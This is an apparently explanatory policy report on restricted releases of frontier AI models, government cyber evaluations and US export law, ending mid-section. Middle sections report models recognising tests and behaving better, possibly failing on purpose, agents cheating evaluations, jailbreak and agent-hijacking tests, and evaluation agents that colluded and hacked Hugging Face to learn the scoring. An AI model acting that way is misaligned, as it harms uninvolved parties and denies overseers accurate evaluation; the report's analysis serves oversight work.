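When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the first users itself. It named eleven outside launch partners for Project Glasswing, including JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Because many maintainers of important free software couldn't have paid for the model, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

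In June Anthropic expanded the program after several weeks of working with US officials, existing partners, the security industry and open-source maintainers. Each new participant had to meet security requirements. This is sensible because each added organization creates another chance for a careless employee or a thief to expose the model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

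The preview began on June 26 with all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* how OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government and got feedback on them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that nobody had explained what made a customer eligible.

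In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people defending computer networks. OpenAI said it was going along with the process as the fastest way to a broad release. It also said that in tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own.

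CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, and the company announced the release that night (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The public got GPT-5.6 on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

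| | Project Glasswing | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the limit | Anthropic | Two White House offices |
| Who chose the users | Anthropic | OpenAI proposed customers and the government responded |
| Number of users | About 50 at first, then about 150 more | A "small group" |
| Main purpose | Repairing important software | Further testing before wide release |
| How it ended | Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview generally | Public release after 13 days |

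The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But it did wait, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and critics call this licensing in practice. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic, so fear may not fully explain its decision.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The process was fairly quick, but without knowing what changed, outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 any safer.

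### What a head start gives defenders

A restricted release lets defenders look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. In early results from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports both companies' figures.

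Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, acknowledged that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the model found. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That claim doesn't cover writing exploits, where the outside evidence for a leap is strongest.

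VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public record of findings after five months. The main list had 82 entries with identifiers from the standard public catalog of flaws and 77 with identifiers from GitHub's advisory database. VulnCheck couldn't reconcile these numbers with Anthropic's figure of 421 fixes. The fixes may still be real, since maintainers often fix bugs without requesting an identifier, but outsiders can't yet check the program's main benefit from public records.

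The value of a head start depends on the slowest part of the repair. Suppose trusted partners get a model 30 days before attackers do. A software maker needs 3 days to find a serious flaw and 10 more to confirm it and write a fix, and its customers take another 21 days to install the update. The whole repair takes 34 days, so the slowest customers are exposed for 4 days. With a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's, the fix would be ready on the day of public release, and those customers would be exposed for 21 days. This assumes that attackers can use the model for attacks as soon as they get it, which its safeguards are supposed to prevent.

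Early access protects more people when it goes to organizations whose repairs many others use. If the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A rural hospital could use the same model to look for mistakes in its own setup, but it may have nobody on staff to do so. It probably can't repair the commercial software it depends on, so it mostly needs others to supply fixes quickly.

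The Treasury's clearinghouse, which the White House launched on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, is partly responsible for distributing those fixes. Companies may hesitate to report flaws to it without the legal protection provided by a 2015 law. That law lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, according to Protect Democracy. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal.

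Restrictions can also leave defenders worse off. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models kept refusing to help with the forensic work, according to the U.S. Senate letter. Arranging trusted access before an emergency would address this better than loosening the safeguards for everyone. But nobody can predict every victim, and an organization without that access when an attack begins may have to use whatever model it can download.

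### Favoritism and delay

A partner that receives a powerful model weeks early can improve its security, but it can also write software faster than its competitors and learn what the next generation of products will do. Protect Democracy points out that competitors don't know what the trusted partners know, and that independent and open-source developers have no apparent way to become trusted partners. Customers of a bank or cloud provider can't find out whether it has access.

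*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, raises the possibility of political favoritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials secretly approve access for the Republican National Committee before an election but deny it to the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. None of this shows that officials have chosen a trusted partner for political reasons, but nobody outside the process can rule it out because the names are withheld.

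The problem remains when companies choose the first users. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave JPMorganChase a tool that a bank outside the program couldn't buy, and it gave security companies an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic did publish the names of its launch partners, so anyone could criticize the selection. As far as the October index shows, the government adds its approval to a list that still starts with the developers' own customers, so a maintainer of vital free software who has never bought anything from OpenAI might not be considered.

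Delay worries developers because a few weeks can decide who has the best model on the market. The U.S. Senate letter also warns that customers who can't predict whether officials will suspend or limit a model may keep American models out of important systems or adopt Chinese ones as a precaution. The shares of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June order to Anthropic. A single stock price is weak evidence of what customers will do, but unpredictable restrictions do give them a reason to avoid American models.

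De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 episode left basic questions about the clock unanswered. Nobody outside knows what starts it, what justifies an extension, or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy would set a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Each review would end in one of five outcomes:

- release
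- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named law

The company would get a written explanation and could appeal to a different government authority.

On paper, developers already have the default that De Mooy wants. The framework is voluntary, so a company can release its model on day 31 or even day 1, but it has no assurance that officials won't respond with an export order. A published deadline would help mainly by making such a response harder to justify. It would also pressure testers, who might approve a model they hadn't finished examining or restrict it as a precaution.

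### Publishing the criteria for trusted partners

Mingyan Liu's October memo for the Federation of American Scientists, which proposed independent assessors for the classified benchmark, also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted-partner status after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be *function-based*, meaning that organizations would qualify because of the work they do.

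Workable criteria for choosing the first users might require an applicant to maintain software that many others rely on, operate critical infrastructure, or find and repair flaws for organizations that do. They would also have to require that the applicant can keep the model secure and act on what it finds. The Linux Foundation would easily qualify. A political party would have trouble showing that it protects infrastructure such as hospitals or power grids, so officials could no longer quietly approve one without breaking their own rules. A small open-source project could apply without first becoming a company's customer.

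Officials could publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the number of organizations accepted and rejected, and show the names to congressional committees. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, and thieves could use a published list to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Neither reason for withholding the names applies to the criteria, so secrecy is a weak objection to this proposal.

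Even with published criteria, officials might have to choose among thousands of qualified organizations for a preview that can safely include only a hundred. They might rank applicants by how many people their repairs would protect, which would favor the largest software companies, or reserve places for smaller maintainers. Liu's plan also depends on developers' cooperation, because under a voluntary framework a developer could agree to the criteria and still nominate only its best customers.

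## What government tests measure and what they have found

Testers who get an unreleased model for up to 30 days can't check everything it might do. A national security evaluation therefore starts with one threat, such as criminals breaking into a company's network, and divides it into tasks that a computer or an expert can score. Most of the published evidence comes from cybersecurity, where scoring is easiest because testers can check whether the model took over the target machine.

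### How an evaluation works

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, uses a public benchmark called ExploitBench to measure how well a model can attack software with a known flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the share of 16 achievements that the model reaches, from crashing the program up to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model can therefore score 40 percent with many partly finished exploits.

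Testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands, look at the results and try again. They also limit how many tokens it may use, which can greatly affect how well it does. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network, its results were still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. An attacker with a bigger budget could therefore achieve more with the same model than the testers did.

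A score means little without a comparison. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for its simulated attack, and it also compares each new model with earlier ones. For chemical and biological threats, testers often measure uplift, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a laboratory planning task with a model's help and 40 others attempt it with only web searches. If 12 people succeed with the model and 4 without it, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. The model might help slightly or a great deal, and officials would have to decide what to do without knowing which.

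Officials also want to know how a model performs beyond the questions on a test. ExecutiveGov describes a NIST publication that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The two can differ, for instance when the model's training data included the published questions. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tasks private.

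### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how much of that ability a customer can still access when safeguards are in place. A very capable model may be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards work, and a model with no safeguards may be harmless because it isn't good at anything dangerous.

*System-level* safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. *Model-level* safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model's weights. When CAISI measured capabilities for its report on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, it turned off the American models' system-level safeguards but left the model-level ones on. Some of the capability scores may therefore be too low, because the final percentage counts a refusal as a failure.

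To test GLM-5.2's own safeguards, the center first sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking that had a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The center then gave the model 10 ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't mention a crime. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, in sessions of up to 300 turns.

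An attacker could therefore leave out the malicious purpose. But refusing every request to write an exploit would also block professionals, such as security researchers who need to prove that a flaw is real. A company that hosts a model can check who is asking and what else they have asked for, but Z.ai can't do this for someone who has downloaded the weights.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The center's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would score badly, so the result is better evidence of how well Z.ai's safeguards work than of the danger of a biological attack.

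### CAISI's agreements with developers

The center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports, and added three more companies in May 2026. Besides early access to models, the agreements cover joint research and testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. One stated aim is to encourage voluntary improvements, so a company may fix a problem before it becomes public.

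By May, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The public has seen only a few. Since mid-2025, all the evaluations of particular models that NIST has listed have been of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The latest covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, 2026.

Developers would probably share less if they expected the center to publish everything. But withholding some results leaves outsiders with government findings mainly on models that the Commerce Department would like customers to avoid. When the center published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The department's preference is a good reason to examine the center's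 methods closely, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### Results for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models

In that first evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, came close to the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. It did worse on several that the company had not reported, including a software test that the center keeps private and a set of hacking challenges. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. NIST reports that the center also found that V4 cost less than other models of similar capability, a change from the 2025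 result on cost.

The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives percentage scores for five models. One of the two cyber tests measures whether a model can build exploits, and the other whether it can solve "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which it breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. In PortBench, the private software test, models rewrite programs in another language. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

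| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

These models score nearly the same on the science test, but Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. Someone who looked only at familiar public benchmarks would conclude that the Chinese models had nearly caught up.

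GPT-5.5 scored 4.9 points higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges. Each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 4, and the two models may be equally good at these challenges. Mythos Preview's lead of 16.5 points on ExploitBench is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If that gap is typical, restricting a hosted American model gives defenders only months before a comparable model is free to download.

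Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

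GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this assessment but 21.4 percent in the center's own report two weeks earlier. Small changes to the setup can move a score by that much, so a gap of two or three points between models' scores in different reports is very weak evidence that one model is more capable.

Kimi K3 also attempted "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. That success rate may be enough for a criminal, who can try many poorly defended companies and needs to get into only one.

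### How large a jump was Mythos?

In tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

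The testers gave the model access to the simulated network, which had no one defending it, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish. A government assessment can therefore go out of date before a model is released, even if the model's name stays the same.

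AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The first rate would make the tasks about 2.8 times longer in a year, and the second almost 6 times longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

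By that point, AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The tests show that the model is very capable, but they can't measure the upper limit of its ability.

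In June 2026, Epoch AI combined public benchmark results into an index of cyber capability. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that month, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits, so the index is a much weaker measure of how well they find new flaws.

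The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But these organizations had also just started spending far more on looking for flaws, helped by Anthropic's usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to use them for this.

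The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. A result from one heavily checked program isn't conclusive, but it is useful because it separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new spending.

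Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos as saying that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years". It also reports Google's May 11 announcement that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google called it the first such case.

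Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal to a small team that has to check every report by hand. For attackers, the model's improvement at writing exploits is probably more important, because it gives defenders less time to install a fix.

### What a clean test result can prove

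Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If 3,000 attempts all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 0.1 percent of attempts would succeed. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

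Published tests are too small to measure success rates precisely. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 flaws, so its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, if those flaws are typical of others like them. It finished the attack "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. The newer Mythos Preview finished that attack six times in ten and GPT-5.5 three times in ten, but two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

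The calculation for jailbreaks also assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers tried 30 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, they have only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 10 percent, a hundred times higher than if all 3,000 attempts were independent. A report that gives only the total number of attempts can therefore make the test seem larger than it was.

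Even the bound of 0.1 percent is optimistic, because it applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. A real attacker can learn from a refusal and try something different. Attackers can also share what works, so one success may be copied thousands of times before the company notices.

In *agent hijacking*, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, which revealed a weakness that the known attacks had missed. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models.

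A company that hosts its model can make it harder for attackers to adapt by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, which keeps any single attacker far below a million attempts. Testers could measure how quickly the company closes these accounts, which may matter more in practice than whether the success rate is 0.1 or 0.01 percent. Closing accounts wouldn't help with an open-weight model, since an attacker can run it privately for as long as they like.

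### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Testers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. The clues can be simple, such as a made-up company with only three employees or a task that resembles a published benchmark.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 percent of real situations, but it recognizes 90 percent of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehavior in only 0.2 percent of tests, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

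Capability tests have a different weakness. A model can fail on purpose, or give up early because it objects to the task. It can't fake a working exploit, though, so a success is good evidence of ability. High scores on a cyber test therefore deserve more trust than low ones, except when an agent cheats, for example by finding the answer online. The center has published a research post on cheating in agent evaluations.

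Testers can make it harder for models to recognize a test by using real documents and ordinary-looking tasks, and by keeping their scenarios private. Private scenarios conflict with a proposal by the physicist Jake Taylor, who says he set up the center at NIST. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret, so that anyone can check the results. But models can learn to recognize public scenarios, so testers could publish some tasks, keep others private, and compare the scores. A model that did much better on the public tasks would deserve a closer look.

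### Too little time

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores are based on a wider range of tasks. The agencies labeled the result as preliminary, and publishing it before the weights came out was probably more useful than waiting to publish a thorough assessment.

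Thirty days with an unreleased model is better, but it is too short for some tests. Researchers running an uplift study have to recruit and train volunteers, then give them time to work. Testers also need time to learn how to get the best results from a new model, so scores from the first week may mostly reflect a poor setup.

Averages from a few attempts can also hide how much a model's performance varies. Repeating each task many times would reveal the variation but leave less time for testing other threats. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged the center to take account of their work on the reliability of AI agents. They were commenting on NIST's voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

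### When the test itself causes harm

Testers have to let a model try to hack to see whether it can. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

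The agents therefore knew they were in a test, and this made them more dangerous to an outside company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, and it had never agreed to be part of the experiment.

Taylor notes that systems from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, hacked outside companies during testing that summer. Developers ran these tests, but a government laboratory that removes a model's safeguards and gives it hacking tools takes the same kind of risk.

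In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. An attack that a hacker tricks the agent into carrying out doesn't count. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't.

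Several of the recommendations would have been relevant in July. The agencies advise testers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and build a way to shut agents down quickly. They also tell testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, they recommend checking and strengthening the containment before restarting the agents. With a 30-day limit, this work could use up much of the remaining time.

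Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. An agent with no internet access can't look up documentation or download ordinary tools, as a real attacker would, and it may detect from the empty network that it is in a test. Testers could copy the websites the agent is likely to need into a closed environment. Copying them costs more and will always leave something out, but it doesn't put uninvolved companies at risk.

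The US agencies' ten incident response practices for rogue AI agents are all voluntary, including the one on notifying the government (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Reports of near-misses would be especially useful, because other testers could fix the same weakness before it hurt anyone. But a developer that has seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models may worry about what officials will do with such a report. The agencies would probably hear about more near-misses if they promised not to restrict a model because of these reports, except in an emergency.

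## When export law reaches an AI model

Developers can decline government testing, but a license requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mandatory. BIS's authority to impose one on an AI model depends largely on definitions it adopted in 2016, before companies sold access to large language models. Most of the legal dispute is about whether those definitions cover a hosted model's answers.

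### Five questions

An export lawyer first asks whether BIS controls the item. Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets their scope, which includes almost everything in the United States and most things of US origin abroad. Published software is one of the exceptions. A developer's unpublished weights are therefore almost certainly subject to the EAR, but exporting them doesn't necessarily require a license. BIS sets many license requirements through the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an *Export Control Classification Number* (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Lawyers call an item that matches no entry *EAR99*, and companies can usually export it without a license unless there is a problem with the recipient or the use.

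The second question is whether there is an export. Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including over the internet, is an export. A deemed export takes place inside the United States and is treated as an export to the country where the foreign person receiving the item most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer from Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A permanent resident of the United States does not count as a foreign person.

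The lawyer then asks who will receive the item and what they will use it for. A control-list entry may apply to every country or only to some, and BIS keeps a separate Entity List of organizations that face extra restrictions. *End-use controls* depend on the recipient's purpose. They can apply even to an EAR99 item if the exporter knows that it will help with purposes such as weapons of mass destruction or certain countries' military intelligence. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) applied these controls to AI training. An exporter may need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve one of these purposes. The rule also covers exporters that ignore warning signs of such a use.

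Some end-use controls apply even without an export, because they also cover "support" that Americans give to the restricted activities anywhere in the world. An American developer that knowingly answered prompts from a Chinese military intelligence service might therefore need a license even if its answers weren't exports. These controls are probably BIS's firmest basis for restricting a hosted model, but they don't cover ordinary foreign customers.

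Finally, the lawyer looks for a *license exception*, which lets a company export a controlled item without applying for a license if the company meets certain conditions, such as storing the item securely.

An "is informed" letter can require a license for an item that isn't on the control list. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The June letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on interim controls for emerging technologies. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

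The second power is an odd basis for a letter about every foreign national. It also covers only exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS can use a letter to require a license for an export, but not to make something else count as an export.

As a more open alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS list models under 0Y521, its temporary category for items it hasn't finished classifying. If the listing included technical criteria, every developer would know what level of ability concerned the government.

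### Sending weights abroad and sharing them with employees

| Case | Is it an export? | What determines whether it needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights to a server abroad | Yes, with an exclusion for securely encrypted files | The control list, the recipient, the use, or a letter |
| Letting a foreign employee in the US handle weights | Probably, if weights are "technology" | The same, with the employee's country as the destination |
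| Answering a foreign user's prompt | Probably not | Mainly whether the developer knowingly supports a prohibited use |
| Giving a foreign user an answer that is itself controlled technology | Yes | The control on the technology in the answer |

Suppose an American developer copies a model's weights to its own data center in Germany. This is an export even though the company is sending the file to itself. BIS excludes unclassified files with end-to-end encryption that meets its security standards, as long as the company doesn't deliberately store them in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The exclusion would cover an encrypted backup but probably not a working copy, because the servers in Germany have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

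If the weights are EAR99, the developer can probably send them to Germany without a license. Knowingly sending the same file to a Chinese military intelligence service would require one, even if no control-list entry mentioned AI.

The foreign employee's case depends on how the law classifies weights. BIS's definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code "(but not object code)". *Source code* is the version of a program that people write and read, and *object code* is the version that a computer runs. Weights resemble object code because people can't read them and a computer needs them to run the model. If they count as object code, a foreign employee in California could copy the whole file without making a deemed export happen.

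BIS treated weights as technology when it wrote a control for them in 2025, and Rozenshtein also calls them "the actual technology item itself". That reading seems better because the weights contain most of what a competitor would need to reproduce the model's abilities. But the employee's job still matters. Someone who only sends prompts through an internal tool never inspects the weights, so their case raises much the same question as a customer's.

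Rozenshtein warns that a strict control on weights could bar the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model. Over time, the control could also make it very hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they rely on.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

BIS defines a *release* of technology or source code as "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals it, or "oral or written exchanges" of it. A user in Canada who asks a hosted model for a cake recipe receives only the recipe, while the model's weights, architecture and source code stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it is "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. It cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

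BIS has taken the same view of cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as not being an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies rely widely on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on BIS's website on June 30, 2026, more than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. A company reading them would not know if BIS had changed its position.

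The Harvard essay also draws an analogy with object code. An expert can sometimes recover source code from object code, but BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone could extract the model's abilities. The analogy works for a foreign student in Boston but not for the user in Canada, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the user in Canada, the better argument is that the model never leaves the server.

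The government might find some support in a rule that BIS added in December 2024. Under this rule, a software key that lets a customer use a program needs the same authorization as the program itself, and the codes a developer issues for logging in to a hosted model are similar. But BIS also calls software keys "software license keys", and the rule describes keys for software or hardware that a company has exported. A customer of a hosted model never receives the program, so this argument is weak too.

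#### The reply from distillation

The Harvard essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that access to a model amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could distill it. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this.

Distillation is a real danger, but it doesn't fit the definition of release. The laboratory never sees the original weights and has to produce new ones with its own computers. Most of the answers it collects also concern subjects that BIS doesn't control. Even if BIS could treat bulk collection as a transfer of the model, that wouldn't justify blocking someone who asks ten questions a day. Distillation is a good reason to write a rule about bulk use by particular companies, but not to conclude that existing rules already cover every foreign user.

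#### The reply from dangerous outputs

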